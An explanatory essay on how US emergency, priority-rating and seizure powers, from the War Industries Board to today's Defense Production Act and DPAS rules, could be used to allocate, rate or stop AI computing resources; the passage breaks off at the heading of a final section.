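# Emergency and priority allocation powers over computing resources

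## What governments might want from scarce computing power

Emergency and priority allocation powers are laws that let a government direct private industry rather than wait its turn in the market. Officials can use them to put the state's orders ahead of everyone else's, ration a scarce material, take over a plant, make a company hand over information, or forbid an activity. Legislatures wrote most of these laws with steel, fuel, shipping, telephone lines and power stations in mind, but US officials have recently turned to them for artificial intelligence. In 2023 the Biden administration used one such power to make AI developers report on their work. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use another against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) examines this episode in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t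 Do to Anthropic*.

Compute is the most tangible thing that emergency and priority allocation laws can act on. It includes the chips, servers, networks and data centres that run AI, and the processing time they supply. A government might want compute for its own models during a war or a large cyberattack. It might also want to keep capacity away from somebody else, know who is building what, or halt a project it considers dangerous. Different statutes serve these aims, each with its own conditions.

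### Training and serving

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, uses compute in two main ways.

A training run produces a model. The chips push batches of text, images or other data through a network of numerical parameters, measure how far off its predictions are, adjust the parameters slightly and repeat the process. Each chip needs results from the others before the next adjustment, so thousands of chips, joined by very fast links, work as one machine for weeks or months. Engineers save copies of the partly trained model and can resume from the latest copy after an interruption.

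Serving a model means running it after training to answer users' requests. Each request occupies a small group of chips for seconds or minutes, and a company can spread the load over data centres on several continents. Halting a training run delays the developer, while halting serving immediately disrupts every customer.

The line between training and serving is not always clear. In the later stages of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, which is a lot like serving. Developers also use a lot of computing power on experiments that never become products. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half to serve around a billion users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that measures the AI industry. In 2024, research and training took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments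 rather than final training runs. An order against "training" would have to specify which of these activities it covered.

### Why large clusters are scarce

Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) notes that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeds supply. Memory is also in short supply. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts US business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre shells at 2.5% of national output in the third quarter of 2026, roughly double its average from 2009 to 2024.

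Chips need a building, cooling, fast networking and a great deal of electricity before they can work as a cluster. OpenAI's disclosures show that its computing fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, which is enough to power some 1.5 million average American homes. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, and weeks or months can pass between the delivery of the hardware and its first use.

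Supply is still growing quickly, with the amount of new capacity added worldwide each quarter doubling about every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Demand has kept pace. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A government that wants a large cluster next year can compete with other buyers for one, but if it wants one this month, it will probably have to use a cluster that belongs to somebody else.

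### Who holds it

Epoch's researchers convert different kinds of chip into "H100-equivalents" so that they can add them up. They divide a chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for differences in how well chips do real work, but it is good enough for comparing how much computing power different owners have.

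Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that, by that measure, five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, equivalent to some 5 million H100s. By the same estimates, all Chinese companies together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

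AI compute is nearly as concentrated geographically. Bogaart and colleagues calculate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports a July 2026 tally of more than 60 very large AI data centres, working or under construction, with capacity equal to roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. China has three of the top 60.

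A US official could reach the owners of most of the world's AI compute with orders to five companies, though some of their machines are in other countries. This concentration of ownership is why US law gets the most attention in discussions of compute allocation powers.

The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train the models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use.

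| Developer | Compute used, December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX, partly with outside investors |

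Epoch AI estimates that these five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10% to 15%. Much of the rest ranks posts and advertisements at Meta and Google, powers features such as AI answers in search, or goes to other cloud customers. A government short of compute in a crisis could therefore start by taking capacity from advertising rather than from the frontier developers, though this would do some harm to the businesses that pay for the data centres.

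Ownership can be complicated. Investors or a property developer may hold a share of a data centre through a joint venture, and lenders may hold the chips as collateral. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to others, and SpaceX now rents some of its own capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal criteria, which is adequate for tracking the industry, but a lawyer drafting an order would need the contracts.

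### Six things a state can do

A government that wants something from this stock of machines has six basic moves. The examples are invented.

- Buy: the Defense Department signs a one-year contract for 20,000 chips with a cloud company that is free to refuse.
- Go first in the queue: a developer has to process a military agency's requests to its model before those of any other customer.
- Ration: officials reserve 30% of every large cloud company's AI chips for cyber defence and leave the rest to the market.
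- Take over: the state occupies a data centre, pays the owner and runs the machines itself.
- Demand information: every company that trains a model above a certain size must tell the government when the run starts and what the safety tests found.
- Order a stop: a regulator tells a developer to halt a training run in its sixth week.

Real statutes do not always fit these divisions. Some let a government force a company to accept a contract, which is more than an ordinary purchase or a better place in the queue. Rationing can also become a stop, since an order that allots no chips to large training runs would halt them. It is unclear whether a court would allow such an order under a law about distributing scarce goods, and the answer may depend on how explicitly the legislature granted the power.

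### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950, or DPA, is the main US statute of this kind. Congress passed it early in the Korean War, drawing on the controls of the Second World War, and gave it seven titles. In 1953 it let four of them expire, including Title II, the power to requisition property, and the title that covered prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Three titles survive:

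- Title I, on priorities and allocations, lets the president put contracts for national defence ahead of other work and control the distribution of materials, services and facilities.
- Title III, on financial support for production, lets him offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to companies that expand the supply of essential goods.
- Title VII, the general provisions, contains the Act's definitions along with powers to gather information, to arrange voluntary agreements with industry and to enrol executives in a reserve for government service.

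Of the six moves, Title III covers buying, Title I covers priority in the queue and rationing, and Title VII covers information. No surviving title expressly lets the president take over a data centre or halt a training run. Doing either would require another statute or a strained reading of this one.

The government has also used some titles more than others. Rozenshtein writes that putting government orders first is routine in defence procurement, including for software and IT services, while forced contracts and allocation are largely untested. He cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Title III, by contrast, mostly involves providing funding, which administrations of both parties have done readily. In October 2026 the Trump administration announced up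 to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027.

Most of the Act is temporary. It has always carried an expiry date, and Congress has renewed it more than fifty times, often late. The latest extension, in a stopgap spending law, moved the date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed that law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Act lapsed for most of a year in 1990 and 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone advises that during a lapse, agencies cannot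 issue new contracts with a priority rating or add a rating to an existing contract, though they can arguably keep placing orders under rated contracts signed earlier. A few sections never expire (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). One of these protects companies from damages claims for complying with an order.

### Declaring an emergency

A president can use several of the powers that matter to compute without declaring an emergency, even though people often call them "emergency powers."

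The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring a national emergency. The president signs a proclamation or an executive order, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Act does not define an emergency, and the president needs nobody's consent to declare one. But he must name the statutes he intends to use, and he gains only the powers those statutes contain.

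An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and renewal takes little more than a notice. Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran was still in force four decades later. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 Congress twice voted to end Donald Trump's emergency at the southern border. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress did not override either veto.

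The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate transactions with a foreign element, but only after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or in large part from outside the United States. Presidential powers over communications networks also require a proclamation, which for wired networks must concern war or the threat of war. The Energy Department, however, can decide for itself that an electricity emergency exists and issue orders about generating or delivering power. The Commerce Department can impose an export licence requirement on a single company by letter, without any emergency.

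The president can use Title I of the DPA without declaring an emergency. The president must judge that a priority is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", which the Act defines to include energy production, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption.

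A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would limit the Title I priority power to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. Its effect on compute might be modest, because a president worried about a model in training could still declare a national emergency on his own authority and then use Title I. But he would have to describe the danger publicly and defend that description every year.

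### What to ask of each power

The first thing to establish about any of these powers is what triggers it, which may be a war, a declaration, an official's finding or just a signature. The second is whom it binds. The owner of the chips, the operator of the data center and the developer renting computing time may be three different firms, and a law that covers one may not cover the others.

What the government can order under the power matters just as much. Moving the government to the front of the line for a service that a company already sells is a mild demand compared with requiring the company to build something new, or to stop. Rozenshtein regards the difference between an existing product and a new one as central to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

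Governments may want powers they can use quickly. A power that takes four months to exercise cannot affect a training run that finishes in three, and a subsidy for a chip factory will not relieve this year's shortage.

Finally, someone has to be able to contest the order. Refusing a DPA order can be a crime, so a company would most likely obey under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges sometimes grant within days. A developer that rents its compute is in a weaker position. If the government addressed its order to the cloud company, the developer could lose access to its chips without receiving an order itself, and the DPA's protection for companies that comply would impede a claim for damages against the cloud company.

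## How wartime governments took control of industrial capacity

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the army and the navy were competing for the same raw materials and finished goods, and offices within the army were competing with one another. President Woodrow Wilson set up the War Industries Board that July to resolve these conflicts. The priority and allocation powers in today's Defense Production Act grew out of that effort and the far larger one of the Second World War.

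### The War Industries Board

The War Industries Board had little statutory basis. According to 1914-1918-online's *War Industries Board* (2014), Wilson built it mostly from executive orders and ad hoc arrangements, and the armed forces kept setting their own procurement priorities. EBSCO reports that the board's first chairman broke down under the strain and that its second resigned because he thought it lacked authority.

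In March 1918 Wilson appointed the financier Bernard Baruch as chairman. Wilson's letter, *Woodrow Wilson to Bernard M. Baruch* (1918), gave him the final decision on everything except prices. When an article was scarce, he would decide whose order came first and what proportion each government buyer received. Wilson also told him to "let alone what is being successfully done".

Baruch's main power over manufacturers was his control of their access to materials. A manufacturer that would not cooperate with war orders could lose the steel or copper it needed for its other products. Formally, he could also requisition supplies and commandeer plants, under powers that EBSCO traces to two Acts of 1916. According to 1914-1918-online, he had to bargain with the big steel and motor companies in practice, although a legend that he was an economic dictator took hold during and after the war. The board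 closed within weeks of the armistice.

Baruch concluded that the next war would need frozen prices and a single all-powerful bureau. Franklin Roosevelt resisted the idea for as long as he could. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) quotes him as seeing no need for a "Poobah, Czar, or Akoond of Swat."

### Too many top ratings

The second attempt began in the summer of 1940 with priority ratings. Officials graded military contracts A, B or C, with ten numbered bands inside each letter, and a manufacturer had to finish A-1 work before A-2 work. A contractor could pass its rating down to its own suppliers, so the steel and ball bearings for a tank could get the same priority as the tank itself.

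The priority grades soon lost their meaning. An official who rated every contract A-1 could not be blamed when one ran late, and contractors had the same reason to rate every subcontract A-1. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later it added AA and AAA above them. People at the time called this "priority inflation".

Pearl Harbor made the problem much worse. In January 1942 Roosevelt created the War Production Board and put Donald Nelson, a former Sears purchasing executive, in sole charge. Nelson left the buying to the armed services and let them keep issuing priority ratings. Congress then gave the services almost unlimited money. *Defensive War*, part of a history of the wartime administration on ibiblio, reports that they placed over $100 billion of contracts in six months, more than the whole economy had produced in any previous year.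 By June, manufacturers were sending Washington as many as 130,000 applications for priority help in a week.

A rating sets an order's rank but not how much material it will get. Suppose a mill can roll 100 tons of steel plate this month, and three shipyards each hold a top-rated order for 60 tons. Under the ratings, the mill must serve the shipyards before a maker of filing cabinets, but the ratings do not determine how the shipyards should share the 80-ton shortfall. The ratings of 1942 also had no expiry date. A committee of the War Production Board was dividing up the expected supply each quarter, but the people issuing ratings did not stay within its figures. A top rating came to be called a "hunting license" because it did not guarantee that its holder would get the material.

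Competition for materials and factories disrupted production. Merchant shipbuilding took steel from the Navy, and the Navy took aluminium from aircraft production. Locomotive works switched to making tanks because the officials buying tanks did not know that the country needed locomotives more. Some new factories never got the labour or metal they needed to run.

Nelson's first fix was the Production Requirements Plan, which became compulsory for some 30,000 metal-using plants in the third quarter of 1942. Each plant reported its orders, stocks and needs, and the board told it how much metal it could buy. In principle, a plant short of copper would no longer receive steel it could not use. But many component makers did not know which tanks or ships their parts would go into, and the board had far too few staff to assess 30,000 reports every quarter.

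Officials also had to reduce demand, because no rationing scheme could have met the Army's original programme for 1942. The programme stood at $62 billion in February. By November the Army had cut it to $31 billion, roughly what industry delivered that year, according to ibiblio's *Full Tide of War*.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

The scheme that finally replaced ratings as the main control was the work of Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who joined the board in September 1942. His Controlled Materials Plan dealt with only three metals: steel, copper and aluminium. Almost every weapon needed at least one of them, so whoever rationed the metals would indirectly ration much else. The plan worked as follows:

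1. Each "claimant agency", a body such as the Navy or the Office of Civilian Supply that spoke for a group of users, estimated the metal its programmes would need.
2. The War Production Board compared the total with the expected supply and fixed an allotment for each agency.
3. The agency cut its programmes to fit and divided its allotment among its main contractors.
4. Every share carried an allotment number, in effect a ration ticket, marked with the programme and the month. Contractors passed these numbers to their suppliers along with their orders.
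5. The numbers ended up at the mills, which filled the orders and reported their shipments to the board.

Makers of general-purpose parts, who sold to any buyer, got allotments directly from the board. Cheating carried a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The plan took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July. It had seven claimant agencies at first and fourteen by the time the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) described it.

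A ticket could not inflate as a rating could, because it stood for a number of tons in a particular period. If the Navy wanted more landing craft than its steel would cover, it had to give up some other ship, and the Navy was better placed to make that choice than a clerk at the War Production Board. Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce the board's figures for the last quarter of 1943:

| Material | Agencies asked for | Expected supply | Board allotted | Agencies passed on to main contractors |
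|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Alloy steel (million short tons) | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

The agencies asked for about 27% more carbon steel than the board expected to have. The board then allotted more than it expected the mills to make, perhaps to keep the mills under pressure. As the last column shows, the agencies left part of their allotments unused after fighting for them, which is odd if steel was truly scarce.

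Landon-Lane and Rockoff take this as a sign that the plan arrived after the shortage had eased. Monthly munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory, and copper production had peaked the month before. Older histories credit the plan with winning the production war, largely because munitions output rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943 (at constant prices), but statistical tests found no acceleration in total output that the plan could explain. Landon-Lane and Rockoff give more credit to the factories ordered in 1941 and 1942, which came into use, and to the government's generous payments. The aluminium maker Alcoa, criticised before the war for expanding too slowly, tripled its production between 1941 and 1943 once federal contracts removed most of the risk.

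The timing argument is convincing on the total volume of weapons. It is weaker on whether the right weapons got the metal, which was the plan's purpose, because an index of total output doesn't measure that. The government thought well enough of the plan to revive it during the Korean War. Time reported that the National Production Authority applied it to the same three metals, again to replace a tangle of stopgap priorities.

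The Controlled Materials Plan was announced in November 1942 and took eight months to become fully operational. Rationing compute could involve a similar delay. Eberstadt's files from those months deal almost entirely with the search for staff.

### Three seizures

Ratings and allotments left owners in charge of their factories. But the government also took over companies more than four dozen times during wartime labour disputes, according to *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020).

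In June 1941, six months before Pearl Harbor, workers went on strike at the North American Aviation plant in Inglewood, California, which made military aircraft. *Executive Order 8773* (Roosevelt, 1941) directed the Secretary of War to take possession of the plant and operate it "through such person or persons as he may designate". The order relied on the Constitution, the laws and the president's position as commander in chief, without citing a particular statute. It left the company's compensation to later orders and provided for the plant's return once private operation would meet the needs of defence. Troops moved in, and within a day the War Department announced that the strike had collapsed (Papers Past, *Army Takes Over Plant*). On 2 July, after the Army had held the plant for a little over three weeks, another order directed the Secretary to give it back (President of the United States,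 *North American Aviation, Inc. Executive order*, 1941).

Two years later, after a strike by nearly 500,000 coal miners, Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, usually called Smith-Connally. It gave the president statutory authority to seize any plant, mine or facility equipped to produce articles that the war effort might require. Roosevelt vetoed the act, Congress overrode him, and he then used it, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*.

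Roosevelt's best-known seizure was of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department-store company whose chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to renew a union contract. In April 1944 Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over its Chicago operations. Avery would not leave his chair, so two soldiers carried him out of the building. The Commerce Department held the company for less than two weeks, during which Avery ran most of it by telephone.

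After another strike that December, the government seized the company's operations in nine cities and put the Army in charge. The legal dispute was over whether a firm that sells and delivers goods is engaged in "production", a question that would matter for a data centre. The district court ruled against the government, but the appeals court reversed, holding that production included handling and transporting goods. Officials returned the properties on 18 October 1945, the day before their reply was due at the Supreme Court. The Court then vacated the appeals court's judgment because there was nothing left to decide.

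In all these cases the government wanted the business to keep running much as before, without the dispute. It rarely needed to supply its own expertise, and in one order Roosevelt told the Secretary of War to leave the existing managers at work "to the maximum degree possible".

### What Congress kept

The Smith-Connally Act lapsed after the war. Its replacement, the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, let presidents seek a court order suspending a strike for up to 80 days but did not let them seize the struck facilities.

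The Defense Production Act of 1950 briefly restored the government's power to seize property. President Truman presented the Act as a continuation of the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, according to the Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. Title II let him requisition private property he thought necessary for national defence. When he seized the steel mills in 1952, he relied on a claim of inherent presidential power rather than Title II, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Title II lapsed the following year, and Congress has not revived it.

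Two older powers to seize plants remain in law outside the Defense Production Act. One, under *Utilization of industry* in the U.S. Code, dates from the Selective Service Act of 1948. The other, under *Industrial mobilization* in the same code, is a 1993 rewrite of earlier army and air force provisions. Under both, the government must first issue a compulsory order and may seize a plant only if the company fails to comply.

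| | Selective Service Act clause (50 U.S.C. 3816) | Title 10 clause (10 U.S.C. 4882) |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The president finds that prompt delivery is in the interest of national security | War, or when "war is imminent" |
| What the government can order | "Articles or materials" whose procurement Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the former Atomic Energy Commission | "Necessary products or materials" of a type the company makes or could make |
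| What it can seize after non-compliance | "Any plant, mine, or other facility" of the company | A plant that makes, or could readily switch to making, arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies" for the armed forces |
| Delay | 60 days of continuous congressional session for orders above $25 million | None |
| Payment to the owner | Fair and just rental | Fair and just rental |
| Criminal penalty | Up to three years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both | Up to three years in prison and a fine |

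The Selective Service clause is partly out of date. Its text still includes a requirement that the president consult a National Security Resources Board, although a 1953 reorganisation abolished both the board and its advisory role under the clause. It also provides for either house of Congress to block a large order by resolution, a kind of veto that the Supreme Court has since held unconstitutional. Even so, an executive order of January 1991 delegated the power to place orders under the clause.

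### Would a data centre count?

A factory that makes chips or assembles servers for the military fits both clauses comfortably. A data centre is a harder case because its output is a service. The building is plainly a "facility", so it can at least fit the wording of the Selective Service clause. But both clauses refer to articles, materials, products or supplies, and neither mentions services, whereas Title I of the DPA covers "materials, services and facilities". A judge would probably assume that Congress left services out deliberately.

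The government's best argument would concern a finished model. Officials could call it a product or an article because it is a file of numbers that a developer can hand over once, like a set of engineering drawings. They could also cite the appeals court's broad reading of "production" in the Montgomery Ward case, although that judgment is no longer binding and concerned a differently worded law. Processing time rented by the hour looks much more like a service. The Title 10 clause is the worse fit for rented processing time because it covers plants for "manufacturing".

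Even if a court accepted compute as an article, the conditions in both clauses would make them hard to use. Under the Selective Service clause, Congress must already have authorised the purchase exclusively for military use. If chips were $25,000 each, an order for just over 1,000 would pass the $25 million threshold and trigger the 60-day wait. Long recesses do not count towards that wait, and a training run could finish before it ended. The Title 10 clause has no waiting period but applies only during war or when war is imminent.

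Both clauses let the government take a plant that has failed to deliver something and use it to produce what the government needs. They are of little use for stopping a model, because a developer in the middle of a dangerous training run has not refused an order for goods, and switching off its machines produces nothing. If the developer rents its chips, the facility isn't its own, and the compulsory order would have to go to the cloud company.

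One provision of the clause might be a useful model for compute law, although it applies only to steel. It lets the president, through the Secretary of Defense, require all US steel producers to set aside an equal percentage of their output for military orders, with seizure as the penalty for refusal.

### Factories and clusters

Wartime allocation relied on factories making standard goods to a government design. An official who knew how many bombers the Army wanted and how much aluminium each required could multiply the two to set an allotment. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) came with detailed instructions on bills of materials, which list what each product requires. Allocating compute to serve a finished model is fairly similar, since an agency can measure how much a typical query uses and estimate the number of queries. Research is different because developers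 change their experiments as results come in, and an official would have trouble telling a padded request for compute from an honest one.

Steel was much the same whichever mill made it, and it could be stored. Computing capacity is less interchangeable. Ten thousand chips in one building with fast links can train a large model, but the same number spread over twenty sites may not be able to, so a compute allotment would have to specify the location and network as well as the quantity. Processing time also can't be stored. When agencies held back part of their steel allotments in 1943, the metal was still available to others the following month, but if an agency reserves more chips than it needs, the hours they sit idle are lost.

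In other respects a cluster is easier to direct than a factory. Converting a locomotive works to make tanks required new tools and months of disruption, whereas a cluster can switch from ranking advertisements to running a model for the military without new machinery, provided someone has the software and knows how to use it. The government also has much less reason to seize a cluster, because it can often rent the capacity it needs and return it afterwards. Concentrated ownership makes control easier too. The Controlled Materials Plan worked through the mills because all the metal passed through them, and a government could similarly work through the five US companies that now own most of the world's AI chips.

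Data centres are harder to take over than factories because many customers may share them. The Army's occupation of the Inglewood plant mainly affected one company, its workforce and the Army's own aircraft. A large data centre may hold the work of hospitals, banks and several AI developers alongside whatever the government wants. Montgomery Ward, with its 30 million customers, is the closer precedent, and the government's aim in that case was to keep the service running.

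## How a priority-rated order would work on a data centre

The United States still uses priority ratings, in a much simpler form than in 1942. The Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), set out in Part 700 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, has only two grades, DO and DX, so officials have less scope for the priority inflation of the Second World War. Rated orders are very common. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* cites a federal audit office's count of more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or nearly 1,000 a day.

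### Who may rate an order for computing

A 2012 executive order divides the president's Title I powers among several departments. Agriculture is responsible for food, Energy for all forms of energy, Health and Human Services for health resources, and Transportation for civil transport. Commerce is responsible for the rest, which an Agriculture Department rule describes as "all other materials, services, and facilities".

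Commerce runs DPAS through its Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) defines an "item" to include technical information, processes and services as well as goods. Commerce therefore has jurisdiction over chips, servers and rented processing time.

DPAS does not cover energy, so a cloud company could not use a rating to get more electricity. It also does not cover communications services that come under a separate 2012 order on emergency communications. The links between chips inside a building are presumably part of the computing service, but an official might need another power to reserve long-distance fibre between two data centres.

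Commerce lets other agencies, such as the Defense Department, rate orders. Each rated order must support a programme that the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security has approved. The permitted purposes include protecting critical infrastructure, "whether physical or cyber-based", so computing time for defending the power grid against hackers could qualify. A private company can rate its own purchases only if it holds a rated order or has official permission.

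### What the order has to contain

A valid rated order has four elements:

- a rating and a programme symbol, such as DO-A1
- a delivery date or dates
- the signature of someone with authority to place rated orders
- a statement that this is a rated order for national defence and that the recipient must follow the DPAS rules

A supplier delivers processing time continuously, so a priority-rated order for compute would need a start date, an end date, a number of chips and a description of the network that joins them. "Immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count as delivery dates.

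Many agencies buy through standing contracts and order goods or services as they need them. If the standing contract is rated but has no delivery dates, each order counts as rated from the day the supplier receives it. An agency with such a contract for cloud services could therefore place a large rated order without negotiating a new contract.

An agency may not use a rating to get more than it needs or to get it sooner than necessary. Compliance is easy enough to check for ball bearings, but much harder for AI research.

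Under Subpart 11.6 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, orders rated DX take priority over those rated DO, and both take priority over unrated orders. Orders with the same rating have equal priority. The Defense Department reserves the DX rating for a small number of its most urgent programmes.

### Accepting or rejecting it

| Order | Time the supplier has to accept or reject |
|---|---|
| DO | 15 working days |
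| DX | 10 working days |
| Emergency preparedness, hazard imminent | Set by the buyer, at least 12 hours |
| Emergency preparedness, hazard has occurred | Set by the buyer, at least 6 hours |

A working day is any day the recipient is open for business, so 15 working days may be just 15 calendar days for a cloud company that operates every day.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2003) requires a supplier to accept "every rated order received" and fill it regardless of its other orders. The supplier may not charge the government more than it would charge anyone else. The government must also pay the going rate, because a supplier need not fill a rated order whose price or terms are out of line with those of similar unrated orders.

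Section 700.13 of the regulation also requires a supplier to reject an order if it cannot deliver on time, or if delivery would interfere with rated orders of equal or higher rank that it has already accepted. The supplier must then offer the earliest date it can manage. It cannot reject a rated order because of a conflict with unrated customers' orders.

The supplier may choose to reject an order in these cases:

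- The buyer will not meet its usual terms of sale or payment.
- It does not supply the item or perform the service.
- It produces the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer is a private company that makes the item itself.
- Filling the order would break another order or rule that Commerce has issued under the same powers.

Amazon and Microsoft rent out AI chips, so they could not claim that they don't offer the service. Anthropic sells access to its models but does not rent out chips, so it could probably reject an order for 20,000 chips. It would have a much weaker case against an order to process a military agency's requests to an existing model first. The dispute about forced contracts includes whether the government can demand a changed model.

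Under the own-use ground, a company that has kept a cluster entirely for its own AI models could turn down an order for time on it. If it has sold some capacity, it has to accept rated orders only up to the amount or share that it sold in the past two years, whichever is greater. SpaceX, for example, could face orders for roughly the share of its chips that it rents to other developers. A developer that owns its chips is less exposed to rated orders than one that rents them from a cloud company, because the cloud company has to accept such orders.

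### Rescheduling other customers

Rated orders go ahead of unrated ones only "as necessary to meet required delivery dates". A cloud company with 20,000 suitable idle chips would not have to move any customers. If it had none, it would decide which customers to move, probably starting with those who pay a low price for capacity it can withdraw at short notice.

This makes a rated order poorly suited to targeting a particular developer. A military agency can require Microsoft to supply 20,000 chips, but the rating alone does not let the agency require Microsoft to take them from OpenAI. But the agency could narrow the choice through its specifications. If it needed 20,000 of the newest chips on one fast network, only a few clusters might qualify, and all of them might be in the middle of training runs.

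When two rated orders conflict, the supplier has to look for a schedule that satisfies both. In the Bureau's example, a DO order is due on 3 June and a DX order on 15 July. If the supplier cannot meet both dates, the DX order takes precedence. If two orders have the same grade, the one with the earlier delivery date takes precedence, and a supplier that still cannot resolve the conflict asks Commerce for "special priorities assistance". A developer training a model under a DO-rated defence contract would therefore have some protection against another DO order but none against a DX order.

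### Passing the rating to suppliers

A company with a rated order has to put the same rating on its purchases of whatever it needs to fill the order. In the Bureau's example, a company with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system must place a DO-A3 order for the semiconductors. The semiconductor supplier then rates its own purchases, and so on along the supply chain.

For AI, the effect of a rated order depends heavily on whether the government buys machines or rents time on them. If the Army places a rated order for servers for its own data centre, the server maker has to pass the rating on to its suppliers of processors, memory and network switches. Orders for the Army's parts could then move ahead of commercial orders at each US supplier.

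An order for rented computing time works differently because, under DPAS, a company may not use a rating to buy "production equipment" or expand its plant without specific permission from Commerce or the agency concerned. The term covers capital equipment that costs $2,500 or more, lasts over a year and is used to provide a service, so it clearly includes a cloud company's AI servers. Without that permission, a cloud company has to fill the order from machines it already has or can buy in the ordinary way, which may mean taking them from other customers.

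The rating also loses its legal force abroad. The 2014 rule explains how US buyers can seek help getting defence items from Canada and six other countries, including the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not among them.

Rated orders already reach parts of the AI supply chain. SkyWater Technology, an American company that makes chips for other firms, publishes a summary of the DPAS rules, and Rozenshtein describes ratings on software and IT services as routine. But no publicly known rated order has taken chips away from a frontier training run.

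### Penalties and protection

A company that wilfully breaks the rules commits a crime. SkyWater Technology's *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025) gives the maximum penalty under the Defense Production Act as a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. For orders based on the Selective Service Act, the maximum is a $50,000 fine and three years in prison.

Those fines are trivial for a company that rents out billions of dollars' worth of chips, but its executives could face prison, and the government can also ask a court for an injunction. SkyWater warns that an injunction could require a supplier to stop all other work until it has completed the rated orders. That would harm a cloud company far more than the order itself.

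Obeying the order may mean breaking contracts with other customers. Section 707 of the Act shields the company from liability for damages or penalties "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court applied this protection to an aircraft maker that had delivered airliners late during the Vietnam War because military work came first. The court extended the protection to informal government requests as well as formal orders.

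The words "directly or indirectly" might also help a developer. If losing its chips made it miss a customer's deadline, it could argue that the delay resulted indirectly from the cloud company's compliance. Section 707 does not mention refunds, and the developer would presumably stop paying for chips it no longer had. But it could not recover the cost of finishing its model late, which might be much larger.

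### A training run loses a fifth of its chips

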